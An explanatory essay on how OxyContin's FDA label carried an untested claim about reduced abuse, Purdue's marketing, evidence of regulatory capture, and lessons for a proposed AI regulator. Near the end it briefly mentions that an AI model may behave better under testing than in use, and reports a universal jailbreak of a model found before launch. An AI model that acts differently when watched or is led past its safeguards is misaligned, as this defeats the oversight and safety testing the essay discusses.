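# OxyContin's FDA label as a warning for AI regulation

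## What did OxyContin's label claim, and what followed?

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller similar to morphine, in a tablet that releases the drug over about twelve hours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 12 December 1995, and Purdue Pharma began selling it the next month. The FDA-approved label included a sentence suggesting that slow release made the drug less prone to abuse, which no study of the drug had tested. By 2000 OxyContin's sales exceeded $1 billion a year, and people were crushing the tablets to snort or inject them. Purdue later pleaded guilty twice to federal charges over its marketing. In debates about artificial intelligence, the case serves as a warning about regulators who grow close to the companies they oversee and about products whose makers profit from overuse.

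In the United States, a company usually cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on people in three phases of increasingly large trials. The first phase mainly tests safety, and the later ones also test whether the drug works. FDA staff review the results and must find that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use (the "indication"), that the factory can make the drug reliably, and that the label is truthful. To prove that a drug works, a company typically needs one or two "adequate and well-controlled" trials, according to Brillient's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned and five Ohio State University academics wrote.

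A drug's label is a technical document for doctors that describes the drug's uses, risks and properties. It also limits what the maker may claim, since a company may not promote a drug for uses outside the label. A statement in the label is therefore worth money to the company, because salespeople can repeat it with the FDA's authority behind it.

### The sentence and its evidence

OxyContin's original label stated that "delayed absorption as provided by OxyContin tablets" is "believed to reduce the abuse ..." (quoted in Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*). Abuse liability is the likelihood that people will take a drug for its psychoactive effect and become addicted. The sentence does not identify who believed this or cite a study.

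Part of the appeal of an opioid is the rush that comes when a large amount reaches the brain quickly. OxyContin's controlled-release tablet let the drug out over hours, so the FDA expected no immediate high and less reason to abuse it. That is plausible for a patient who swallows the tablet whole, but the slow release depended on the tablet staying intact. Anyone who crushed it and snorted the powder, or dissolved it in water and injected it, got the twelve-hour dose at once.

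That dose was also large, because it had to last. Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003) that, according to Purdue's conversion guide, one OxyContin tablet replaced two tablets of the older oxycodone products Percodan or Tylox and held twice as much oxycodone as one tablet of either. The slow-release design behind the label's reassuring sentence therefore also made a broken tablet more attractive to abuse than the older products.

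The FDA knew some of the risk. The same label told patients not to break, chew or crush the tablets, because they could absorb a potentially toxic dose. GAO described this warning as customary for controlled-release drugs, but thought it might have shown some people how to abuse OxyContin. GAO said the agency failed to recognise that people could dissolve the tablet and inject it. This only partly excuses the agency. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* reports that it was already known by the 1996 launch that crushing could extract 68% of a tablet's oxycodone.

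Critics and Purdue disagree about the quality of the rest of the evidence in OxyContin's file. Kolodny (2020), in *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis*, counts only one adequate and well-controlled trial, a two-week study of people with osteoarthritis. Purdue Pharma's *News and Media* (2019) counts 24 studies, including six well-controlled clinical studies. None of these studies tested whether people would abuse the drug less.

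Years later, Purdue ran a trial to get credit for a redesigned tablet, which gives an idea of what a test would have involved. Recreational opioid users who were not dependent snorted the new tablet, finely and coarsely crushed, and the researchers compared it with the original and with pure oxycodone, according to an FDA board. The FDA testified in September 2005 that it decided drug by drug, based on the data it had, whether to require abuse liability studies. It approved OxyContin in 1995 without one, and a medical reviewer on the application, Curtis Wright, later worked for Purdue.

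### From the label to the doctor's office

Alpert and colleagues call the label's sentence about delayed absorption a cornerstone of Purdue's first marketing campaign. Purdue's salespeople went well beyond it, turning a hedged belief into a flat comparison with competing drugs. When the Justice Department prosecuted Purdue in 2007, it described training sessions that used graphs exaggerating how much steadier OxyContin kept the level of drug in the blood than short-acting opioids did. Sales supervisors learned from the graphs, falsely, that OxyContin caused less euphoria and had less potential for abuse. Wolfe (2020) quoted this passage to an FDA committee in *Testimony of Sidney Wolfe, MD*. Purdue's materials also cited a hundred-word letter, printed in a medical journal in 1980, to put the risk of addiction at "much less than one percent".

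Purdue aimed this message at general practitioners as well as cancer specialists, because long-term pain from other causes was a far bigger and mostly untapped market. It increased its sales force from 318 to 671 and its list of target doctors from 33,000 to 94,000, according to *Harmful Marketing*. Representatives earned $55,000 a year on average, plus bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000. In 1998 the company began sending a promotional video to doctors (15,000 of them, according to CASW's *What Happened to the Poster Children of OxyContin?*). The rules required Purdue to submit the video to the FDA at the time, but it did not.

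Drug companies must file promotional material with the FDA when they first use it, but the agency does not generally approve it beforehand. Even a company that follows the rules can therefore show the material to doctors before the FDA acts. In 2001 the FDA received about 34,000 pieces of promotional material. In 2002 it had 39 staff positions to oversee the promotion of every prescription drug in the country.

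OxyContin sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000. Prescriptions for pain other than cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, according to The Conversation's *How Purdue Pharma helped spark the opioid epidemic*. By 2003, nearly half of all OxyContin prescribers were primary care physicians. The number of people who admitted to having used OxyContin non-medically also rose, from about 400,000 in 1999 to 1.9 million in 2002 and 2.8 million in 2003, according to the FDA.

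### The corrections, 2000 to 2026

The FDA first formally objected in May 2000, four years after launch, with an "untitled letter", the milder of the two kinds it sends. The letter was about an advertisement in a medical journal and did not address the label. In the advertisement, Purdue had misdescribed the patients in whom it had studied OxyContin and had suggested, without support, that doctors could use the drug as the first treatment for osteoarthritis pain.

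In July 2001, the sentence about delayed absorption was removed from the label after five and a half years, and the FDA added a boxed warning, its strongest kind. In the 2001 *OxyContin CII (Oxycodone HCl Controlled-Release) Tablets Package Insert*, the boxed warning opens by stating that the drug has "an abuse liability similar to morphine". A later *Brief Summary of Prescribing Information* still described addiction in properly managed patients as rare, though it acknowledged that there were no data on its true incidence.

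The same revision changed the indication. The 1995 text covered moderate to severe pain that needed an opioid "for more than a few days". The new text covered such pain when a patient needed a continuous, round-the-clock opioid "for an extended period of time". The FDA considered this narrower because it ruled out short courses. In 2002 documents that Brillient quotes, Purdue staff wrote that the change had expanded the indication and "created enormous opportunities", and that a competitor would probably never get so broad a label. Both views were partly right, because the new wording excluded some patients by duration but explicitly included long-term use, for which a two-week trial is thin evidence. Like the old wording, it set no limit by type of pain. In January 2002 the FDA asked ten outside experts whether to narrow opioid indications to keep companies from marketing the drugs for common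 chronic pain, and they advised against it. By Kolodny's account, eight of the ten had financial ties to drug companies.

A year later, in January 2003, the FDA sent Purdue a more serious kind of letter about two advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The advertisements left out the boxed warning's information on abuse and fatal risks, and the FDA said they "grossly overstate the safety profile of OxyContin". It ordered Purdue to stop using them and to plan how to correct the impression they had left with doctors. Purdue called the matter an honest misunderstanding and suspended the advertisements.

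In 2007, the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding, the offence of selling a drug with false or misleading labeling or promotion, and agreed to pay $634.5 million in penalties. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors. The Justice Department's investigators had recommended felony charges, according to ProMarket's *OxyContin Academic Marketing*, and the department sealed the investigative record, which kept the evidence of how Purdue had sold the drug from the public for another decade.

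Purdue meanwhile worked on a tablet that would resist crushing. The FDA turned down the first application, partly because the supporting studies were poor and partly because Purdue planned to keep selling the strongest doses in the old form under the same name. Doctors might then have assumed that those tablets resisted abuse too. The agency approved a revised version in April 2010. The new tablet is hard to break and turns into a thick gel in water. In 2013, after reviewing laboratory, clinical and post-sale data, the FDA let Purdue describe it as abuse-deterrent. It also ruled that the original's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, now that a version existed with the same therapeutic effect, and announced that it would accept no generic copies of the old tablet. Besides protecting the public from the easily crushed version, this shielded Purdue from cheap competitors. *Purdue's development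 of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a study of the company's internal documents, interprets the work as commercially motivated.

Whether the redesign reduced harm is doubtful. In September 2020 two FDA advisory committees, meeting jointly, voted on the studies that the agency had required:

| Did the new tablet meaningfully reduce... | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
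| abuse by snorting or injecting? | 20 | 7 |
| abuse of OxyContin overall? | 2 | 26 |
| the risk of opioid overdose? | 1 | 26 |

Advisers had foreseen before approval that a crush-resistant tablet would not protect someone who swallowed too many. The 2020 committees also thought some people had probably switched to heroin. Several economic studies support that, but FDA researchers who looked for the effect did not find it.

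Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits. In 2020 it pleaded guilty for the second time and agreed to an $8.3 billion settlement. A judge confirmed the final bankruptcy plan in November 2025, and another judge removed the last obstacle by sentencing the company on 28 April 2026 (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal sentence*, Associated Press). The plan took effect on 1 May, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness* (2026), and Reuters reported that day that Purdue had ceased operations (Knauth, 2026). Under a $7.4 billion settlement, Purdue's successor is Knoa Pharma, a nonprofit that will focus on treating opioid addiction.

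### How much of the epidemic was OxyContin's doing?

In 2003, GAO could not establish whether abuse was worse where more OxyContin was available, because the data on abuse were too poor. Purdue's spokesman welcomed this finding, saying there was no clear indication that the company's marketing had led to abuse, according to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma Made Improper Claims Regarding Painkiller OxyContin, GAO Report Says*.

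The best answer since then comes from four economists, Alpert and colleagues, who found something close to a natural experiment. In 1996, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to use special state forms in triplicate to prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs, including OxyContin. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept a copy, and the third went to a state monitoring agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's focus groups before launch showed that few doctors in these states would prescribe OxyContin, and its researchers advised promoting the drug only in other states.

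The economists compared the two groups of states before and after the launch, with this model:

deaths(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + Σₖ β(k) × N(s) × 1[t = k] + error

The term deaths(s,t) is the overdose death rate in state s in year t. The term α(s) accounts for permanent differences between states, and γ(t) accounts for nationwide changes in each year. N(s) is 1 for a state without triplicate forms in 1996 and 0 for the five states that had them. Each β(k) measures how much the gap in death rates between the two groups had changed by year k. If OxyContin increased overdose deaths, β(k) should be near zero until 1996 and rise afterwards.

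Before 1996, states that required triplicate prescription forms had higher overdose rates than states that didn't, though the trends were similar. Within a few years, the states without the forms had the higher rates. They received about 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person in 2000. Their extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people averaged 1.3 a year in 1996–2000, 4.5 in 2001–2010 and 7.8 in 2011–2017. If they had been triplicate states when OxyContin launched, they would have had an estimated 34% fewer drug overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths over the whole period.

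Five states is a small comparison group, so much of the paper tests whether the result holds up. Hydrocodone, a similar opioid that the triplicate rules mostly did not cover, sold almost equally in both groups, so a general difference in attitudes to painkillers is an unlikely cause. Suicides and alcohol-related liver deaths showed no similar change in 1996. A search found no other group of five states with such low growth in overdoses in all three periods.

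The most telling evidence comes from Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped their triplicate forms in 1994. If the forms had created a lasting habit of caution, overdose deaths in these states should have stayed relatively low, but they rose like those in states that had never had the forms. The economists conclude that Purdue's choice of where to market in 1996 drove the difference between states, and that the pattern reinforced itself because its salespeople kept returning to the doctors who already prescribed the most. This conclusion is well argued but indirect, because the economists had no state-by-state figures for launch spending and relied on Purdue's plans and on payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016. Their estimate that OxyContin's introduction explains 79% of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996 is a rough extrapolation and deserves less weight than the state comparison.

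This evidence does not isolate the effect of the label sentence, because doctors in every state had the same label. If anything, the comparison between states suggests that the sentence did little on its own, since doctors in Texas and New York could read it too and prescribed far less. Sales also kept rising after the FDA removed the sentence, reaching $3.1 billion in 2010, although by then many doctors had spent five years hearing the claim. The sentence most likely supported a sales message that went further than the label did, but these data cannot show how many prescriptions resulted from that support.

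Purdue's defenders argue that the company was one actor among many. One of its lawyers blamed doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who obtained the pills illegally. A stronger argument points to changes in medicine itself. From 1986, the World Health Organization and others warned that doctors were leaving serious pain untreated. *Management of pain in the cancer patient* recounts that teachers relied on two much-cited studies from the 1980s to tell students that pain patients rarely became addicted. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* describes how two American pain societies endorsed opioids for chronic pain other than cancer in 1996, and how many states then lifted penalties for long-term, high-dose prescribing. From 2001, hospitals had to meet pain-treatment standards to keep their accreditation.

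All of that happened, and it helps explain why so many doctors were willing to listen to Purdue. It does not explain the gap between the two groups of states, because these changes were mostly national and should have increased the use of both hydrocodone and OxyContin. Medical opinion was also not wholly independent of Purdue, which paid for pain conferences and for doctors to speak at them. Alpert and colleagues accept that economic and cultural causes may also have contributed, alongside the drug.

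The later waves of deaths make Purdue's share of responsibility even harder to estimate. *Is Europe facing an opioid crisis like the United States?* reports that heroin became the main driver of deaths from about 2010 and illicit fentanyl from about 2013, while policymakers were concentrating on cutting prescriptions. Alpert and colleagues attribute much of this to a delayed effect of OxyContin, because the gap between the two groups of states reappeared in heroin deaths and then in fentanyl deaths. Someone who gives more weight to the drug trade, or to how officials cut off the legal supply, would attribute a smaller share of these deaths to Purdue.

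The cuts in prescribing also hurt people who were taking opioids for pain. About a fifth of American adults live with chronic pain, and some had used these drugs for years when their doctors reduced or stopped them. In April 2019 the FDA warned that it had received reports of severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain, psychological distress and suicide among patients whose doctors had cut them off suddenly. Alpert and colleagues do not put a value on the pain relief that OxyContin provided, so their estimates cover only its harms.

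## Was the FDA captured, or did it make a mistake?

The FDA completed its medical review of OxyContin with Purdue's help, and Curtis Wright, the medical reviewer, later took a well-paid job at the company. Many people see this as regulatory capture, in which an industry influences regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. Wright has denied discussing a job with Purdue while he was at the FDA, and prosecutors never charged him. The facts also fit a reviewer who got the science wrong and changed jobs a few years later.

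### What Wright did

The most reliable source is the *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which Purdue and federal prosecutors signed for the 2007 guilty pleas in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia. Purdue applied for approval of OxyContin in late December 1994. Around 24 October 1995, the FDA completed its medical officer's reviews of the drug's safety and efficacy "with PURDUE's assistance". The *Agreed Statement of Facts* does not explain what this assistance was or name Wright.

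Patrick Radden Keefe's book *Empire of Pain* (2021) gives a fuller account, drawing on a confidential memo that prosecutors wrote in 2006. According to the memo, Purdue employees rented a room near Wright's office and spent days there helping him write his reviews. Companies frequently consult the FDA about the design of their trials, as Brillient notes, but that is different from helping the agency write its reviews of those trials.

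The finished reviews were cautious, though. The reviewer found OxyContin about as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone and added, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." He saw no significant advantage beyond less frequent dosing, and advised that "care should be taken to limit competitive promotion". Purdue's staff probably would not have dictated those conclusions. Yet seven weeks later the FDA approved a label suggesting the kind of advantage the reviewer had found no evidence for.

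Two episodes from 1993 look worse for Wright. An FDA toxicologist wanted Purdue to test the addiction potential of crushed tablets, but Purdue refused and Wright agreed with the company. According to Egilman, Collins and colleagues, Wright also warned Purdue that March that others at the FDA thought the drug inappropriate for osteoarthritis and would not approve even a trial protocol for it. He suggested rewriting the protocol to present osteoarthritis patients as a model for studying pain, not as the drug's intended users. Purdue later used the completed study to market OxyContin for osteoarthritis. Egilman and Collins have both consulted for the plaintiffs' side in opioid lawsuits, so they are not neutral. But if their account is accurate, Wright helped Purdue get around his colleagues' objections.

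Wright left the FDA shortly after the approval for Adolor, another drug company. In 1998 he joined Purdue as executive director of medical research, according to Bustle's *Former FDA Official Dr. Curtis Wright Defended His OxyContin Approval*. His first-year compensation was at least $379,000, roughly three times his previous salary, according to the prosecutors' memo. In a 2018 deposition, Wright said that a recruiter had called his home twice and that his wife had pressed him to take the call. In a 2003 deposition, while a Purdue executive, he testified that he still believed addiction to OxyContin was rare. He relied on federal guidelines that were based on the hundred-word 1980 letter Purdue used in its marketing.

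No court has tested the allegations about the review. In a memo dated 6 October 2006, Justice Department prosecutors recommended charging Purdue's top executives with conspiracy, money laundering, and wire and mail fraud. According to Posner's *JUST UNSEALED* (2020), senior officials, including the head of the Criminal Division, authorised only a narrower misbranding case, which ended in guilty pleas in 2007. Wright was not a defendant in that case. The Cinemaholic's *Curtis Wright* reports that a 2006 Justice Department document implicated him as a conspirator but that he was never indicted. According to ProPublica, lawyers in Kentucky's lawsuit questioned Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned Purdue, under oath, but that case ended in a $24 million settlement.

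### Who wrote the sentence?

Purdue has always said that the FDA added the label's statement about delayed absorption. Robert Reder, the Purdue employee who discussed the label with the agency, testified that he never raised the idea and that, as best he could recall, someone at the FDA added the statement on their own initiative. The company quoted his testimony in Marketplace's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Response* (2017) and said that Wright remembered it the same way. But Wright has testified that he could not recall who suggested the statement.

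Purdue had a motive to add the sentence. It is missing from a draft label of December 1994. In February and March 1995, Purdue ran focus groups with forty doctors, some of whom worried about addiction. According to this research, "the biggest negative" of the drug was its abuse potential. By August 1995 the sentence was in the label. Purdue denies any connection, and the timing alone cannot prove one. But Reder's version also suits his employer, because it shifts the blame to the FDA. Marketplace's *The sentence that helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017) treats the authorship as unresolved, which seems right.

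A lawyer questioning Reder implied that the sentence had replaced an admission that nobody had studied the tablet's abuse liability. Reder replied that the new wording was "a more general statement", based on the hypothesis that slower-acting drugs are less attractive to abuse. If the lawyer was right, the edit replaced an acknowledged gap in the evidence with a reassurance. The FDA is responsible for that change, whoever proposed it, because it approved the label.

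### Does the case meet a test for capture?

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Firms want things that only the state can provide, such as barriers to new competitors, and they offer politicians votes and money in return. The theory explains why an industry might welcome regulation, but it is less useful for judging a single decision, because it treats capture as normal and gives no way to distinguish a captured agency from a careless one.

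Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), defining capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must therefore say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour. They must also show that the industry intended the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

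The public interest fairly clearly required an OxyContin label that claimed no more than the studies showed and warned about addiction as clearly as the labels of similar drugs did. Egilman and colleagues compare it with three other labels. The label of MS Contin, a controlled-release morphine tablet from the same corporate family, stated that repeated use could cause psychological and physical dependence. The label of a rival morphine product warned doctors that people with a history of substance abuse were at greater risk. In Austria, OxyContin's package insert advised that treatment for non-cancer pain should be brief, with interruptions to limit dependence. From 1997 to 2001, the American label had no addiction warning in its main warning sections.

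The FDA's policy therefore departed from the public interest in Purdue's favour, but it is harder to show that this happened consistently. The FDA's marketing division, which reviewed Purdue's launch materials in the same months, was much less accommodating. Purdue wanted to claim that OxyContin gave "fewer 'peaks and valleys'" in blood levels than immediate-release oxycodone, beside a graph that showed only OxyContin. On about 20 December 1995, eight days after the approval, the division suggested that Purdue show both drugs in the graph. Purdue told the FDA in January 1996 that it had deleted the claim, then taught a version of it to its sales managers in 1998. Purdue would not have needed to hide this from the FDA if it had captured the whole agency.

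The evidence on Purdue's intent and actions is mixed. Purdue clearly wanted to reassure doctors about abuse, and it helped with the medical review, which could have influenced the outcome. But no evidence links that help to the label sentence, and Reder, who gave the only detailed testimony on the point, denied a link. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, it is reasonable to suspect that capture produced the sentence, but nobody has proved it. The writing of the review comes closer to meeting that standard, because both sides admitted in court that Purdue took part in it, but the review's conclusions were not the ones Purdue would have wanted.

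Kolodny has better evidence of intent and action for the years that followed. Drug companies paid up to $35,000 each to attend private meetings with FDA staff about how to run pain trials. He says these meetings led the FDA to accept a trial design in which every participant first takes the opioid for four to six weeks. Researchers then drop anyone who doesn't tolerate it or find it helpful, and randomly assign the rest to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Many who switch go into withdrawal, which increases their pain and makes the opioid look better. The design can legitimately test whether people who respond to a drug keep benefiting from it. But here drug companies paid for access, and the FDA accepted a method that favoured their products and affected a whole class of drugs.

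### Explanations that do not need capture

The FDA explains its decision as an honest scientific error. John Jenkins, a senior official, told the Senate in 2002 that the agency had expected slow release to deter abuse "when taken properly". The agency relied partly on MS Contin, which had been on sale for years without significant reports of abuse. Purdue cites several studies in support. In one, published in 1995, an extended-release form of the tranquilliser alprazolam had less abuse liability than the immediate-release form. A 1993 paper suggested that the same might be true of controlled-release opioids.

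These studies make the belief reasonable, but they do not justify the sentence in the label, because they concern how quickly a drug takes effect, and crushing a tablet removes the delay. Jenkins's condition, "when taken properly", was not in the label. In November 2000, Purdue inserted similar wording, "when used properly for the management of pain", and told its sales representatives to use the new version. MS Contin's record is also an odd basis for the claim, because MS Contin's own label had no such sentence.

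Wright defended himself in similar terms in 2017, saying it came as "a rather big shock to everybody" that people ground up, snorted and injected the tablets. The scale of the abuse may have surprised him, but he should have known it was possible from the toxicologist's request in 1993 and the label's warning against crushing.

A better defence is that the FDA was thinking about patients who take the drug as directed, when it should have been thinking about people who misuse it. For many drugs, a regulator can judge safety by assuming that patients follow the label. Brillient points out that this does not work for opioids, which also affect people who misuse them and those around them. The National Academies, which the FDA had asked for advice, recommended in 2017 that the agency take this wider harm into account. A reviewer in 1995 who pictured a patient in pain swallowing a whole tablet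 could sincerely believe that slow absorption made the drug safer. But abuse liability mostly concerns people who do not take the drug that way, so the sentence applied reasoning about patients to people who misuse the drug.

The FDA also depended on Purdue for data, and a reviewer who wanted more had to ask for it. This made it easy for the question of crushed tablets to go unanswered. Somebody did ask it, but Wright did not insist on an answer.

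The FDA's weak powers after approval explain even less of the original mistake, because in 1995 it already had the power to delete the sentence from the label. They do help explain the slow correction. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the FDA could not require a company to run a programme to manage a drug's risks, and had to rely on voluntary agreements such as the one Purdue made in 2001.

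The most likely explanation is a mixture of capture and error. Wright and others at the FDA probably believed what the label suggested, since many pain specialists did too. His closeness to Purdue may then have made the error less likely to be caught, because someone less inclined to help the company would have had more reason to insist on the toxicologist's test.

### Do future jobs make regulators lenient?

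Wright's move was not unusual. Kolodny reports that both principal FDA reviewers of OxyContin went on to work for Purdue, and that several other officials involved in opioid approvals later joined opioid makers. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010 (*Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers*, *BMJ*, 2016). Fifteen of them, more than half of those who had left the agency, later worked or consulted for the drug industry.

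In *Science*, Charles Piller (2018) found that of 16 reviewers who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left for new jobs, 11 were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated. That share applies only to the reviewers who left, not to all reviewers. Neither study compares the reviewers' decisions, so they show how common the revolving door is but not whether it changes approvals.

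Patents offer a better test, because examiners make many similar decisions about applications from many firms. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked examiners' decisions at the US patent office to their later jobs at law firms that handle patent applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The extra patents also appeared to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. This pattern is hard to explain by friendship with a single employer, and it suggests that people can become more lenient without any deal, because they know who might hire them. If so, Wright's denial of early job talks does less to rule out capture than it seems to.

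The prospect of a job in industry can also give ambitious officials a reason to be strict, because a firm that wants protection from a regulator may prefer to hire someone who was a tough and knowledgeable official there. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, using the career paths of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the results were consistent with the idea that lawyers who hope to move into private practice enforce the law more aggressively. But there were signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defending firms employed more former SEC staff.

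An SEC lawyer can demonstrate skill by winning a case in public, but a drug reviewer who demands another study mostly delays a future employer and adds to its expenses. Outsiders rarely hear about it. On balance, Wright's position was closer to the patent examiners' than to the SEC lawyers', though neither group closely resembles someone deciding on a single drug.

### What would the proposed remedies have changed in 1995?

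Kolodny wants limits on the jobs that FDA staff can take after leaving. US law restricts former officials from representing a company before the government on matters they handled, but it generally lets them work for that company. A cooling-off period would temporarily bar that work too. A one-year ban might not have affected Wright, since he went to Adolor first and joined Purdue more than two years after the approval. A longer ban would have delayed his move to Purdue. A ban of either length would have altered the review only if he was already thinking about industry jobs in 1995, and it would not have corrected a sincere mistake. Long bans also make it harder for an agency to recruit specialists, who are scarce and can earn much more elsewhere.

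If both principal reviewers later went to Purdue, requiring a second signature from the same small group might have added little protection. It would have helped to require the agreement of someone with a different job, such as the toxicologist. Purdue would then probably have had to test crushed tablets or explain in writing why not.

Publishing the medical reviews on the day of approval would have been the cheapest of these changes, and probably the most useful against what Purdue did next. Some of Purdue's supervisors had seen the reviews, so the company knew that the FDA's reviewer would not allow a "better" claim, but a doctor listening to a Purdue salesperson in 1996 had only the label. Brillient recommends that the FDA be as open as possible about its opioid decisions, and describes a later case. In 2014 Purdue asked to promote the benefits of its crush-resistant tablet in the label,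 and the FDA arranged a public meeting of its advisers for July 2015. Purdue received the briefing papers in June and withdrew the request. The FDA cancelled the meeting, so the public never heard the evidence discussed.

Publication would work even better if it included each draft of the label, with a note of who proposed each change and on what evidence. In 1995, whoever proposed the sentence about delayed absorption would have had to put their name to it and cite a study of OxyContin that supported it, and no such study existed.

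## What does the case suggest for an AI regulator?

Writers on AI regulation often invoke the drug industry, but few discuss OxyContin, and those who mention opioids usually do so in passing. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) groups "Big Pharma" with tobacco and oil as industries whose tactics AI companies now use. The drug scandals it describes are thalidomide and a Pfizer antibiotic trial in Nigeria.

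In 2024 a reader replied online to a report on what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The reader argued that the FDA works to prevent risks it has already thought of but responds badly to others, such as the opioid epidemic. Since nobody understands the risks of AI well, a similar agency for AI would be strict about some dangers and slow to respond to the rest.

This is partly right about OxyContin, but the risk was not new to everyone at the agency. Its own toxicologist had asked for a test of crushed tablets and did not get one. So the FDA had the foresight it needed, but it had no rule that such an objection must stay open until someone answered it with data. An AI regulator could adopt that rule without first understanding every risk of AI.

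### The proposal for an "FDA for AI"

The idea has had supporters inside the industry. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke those licences if necessary. The emeritus professor Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime". Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to the snake-oil trade.

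AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. Its main lesson from the FDA is that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, because the company cannot earn anything from it until the regulator is satisfied. Afterwards the FDA can still order recalls and watch for harms, but its record is much weaker. For example, the FDA could have refused the sentence about delayed absorption in OxyContin's label before the launch, but took years to remove it afterwards.

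Drug companies learned how their products worked largely because an agency demanded evidence, and the AI Now Institute hopes a regulator could make AI companies learn how theirs work. The institute also wants evidence of benefits, since a regulator can't weigh risks against benefits that no one has measured. OxyContin shows that this approach is limited by what the regulator asks for, because the FDA received the studies it required but did not require one on abuse.

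The institute also describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA is not rigorous enough. With OxyContin that defence largely failed, because many doctors took their information from the label and Purdue's salespeople. AI has few equivalents of the prescribing doctor, so there would be even fewer checks on a regulator's mistake.

The institute's warnings are about money and staff. By one 2022 estimate, company fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and regularly reports to companies on how it spent their money and whether it met its deadlines. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. An AI regulator might also need to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose own AI products it would oversee. The evidence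 about OxyContin's approval supports the worry about staff more than the worry about fees, because the suspicion there concerns one reviewer's closeness to one company.

Opponents of an FDA for AI warn that it would cause delays and protect large companies. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the institute quotes, call the idea a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Delay does the most harm when a new product does something that existing ones cannot. Delaying OxyContin would have done little harm, because patients could already get ordinary oxycodone, which worked about as well. A new AI model may be far more useful than the one it replaces, so the same delay could do more harm.

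OxyContin's history also gives some support to the worry about large companies, because the FDA protected Purdue's sales as well as the public when it refused to accept generic copies of the old tablet. The AI Now Institute concedes that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition between drug companies.

### Where a model differs from a tablet

Daniel Carpenter, who helped set the standard for capture that the OxyContin case only partly meets, has also examined whether the FDA's methods would suit AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls those methods approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step, such as release. The power to require tests and the power to withhold approval reinforce each other. The company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard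 is higher than its own. It also has a reason to behave well because it will need the regulator's approval for another product later.

This works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product (a molecule) and the company responsible for it. Scientists also know most of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. The regulator can also tell when a trial is taking place, and it is hard to sell much of a new medicine in secret.

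Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Developers and customers can change a model after release by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. The company that deploys a model is often not the one that built it, and may lack the information to test it. Some possible harms have never happened, so no one can estimate their probability. Testers mostly look for failures they have already imagined. Before 2008, for example, nobody running banks' stress tests tested for a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use. Since others could steal or misuse a model before its release, a regulator might have to approve the training itself.

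Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect it, and the high cost could keep the number of companies small enough to supervise.

OxyContin met almost all of the conditions in this analysis, yet the FDA approved an untested claim about it. The agency had a defined tablet, a known company and a danger that its own toxicologist had named. The conditions make good regulation possible, but someone still has to ask for the right test.

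The right test for a drug or an AI model covers what people will do to it. Crushing a tablet modifies it after sale, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. That is roughly the test the FDA's toxicologist wanted in 1993, although the British institute could not block the release.

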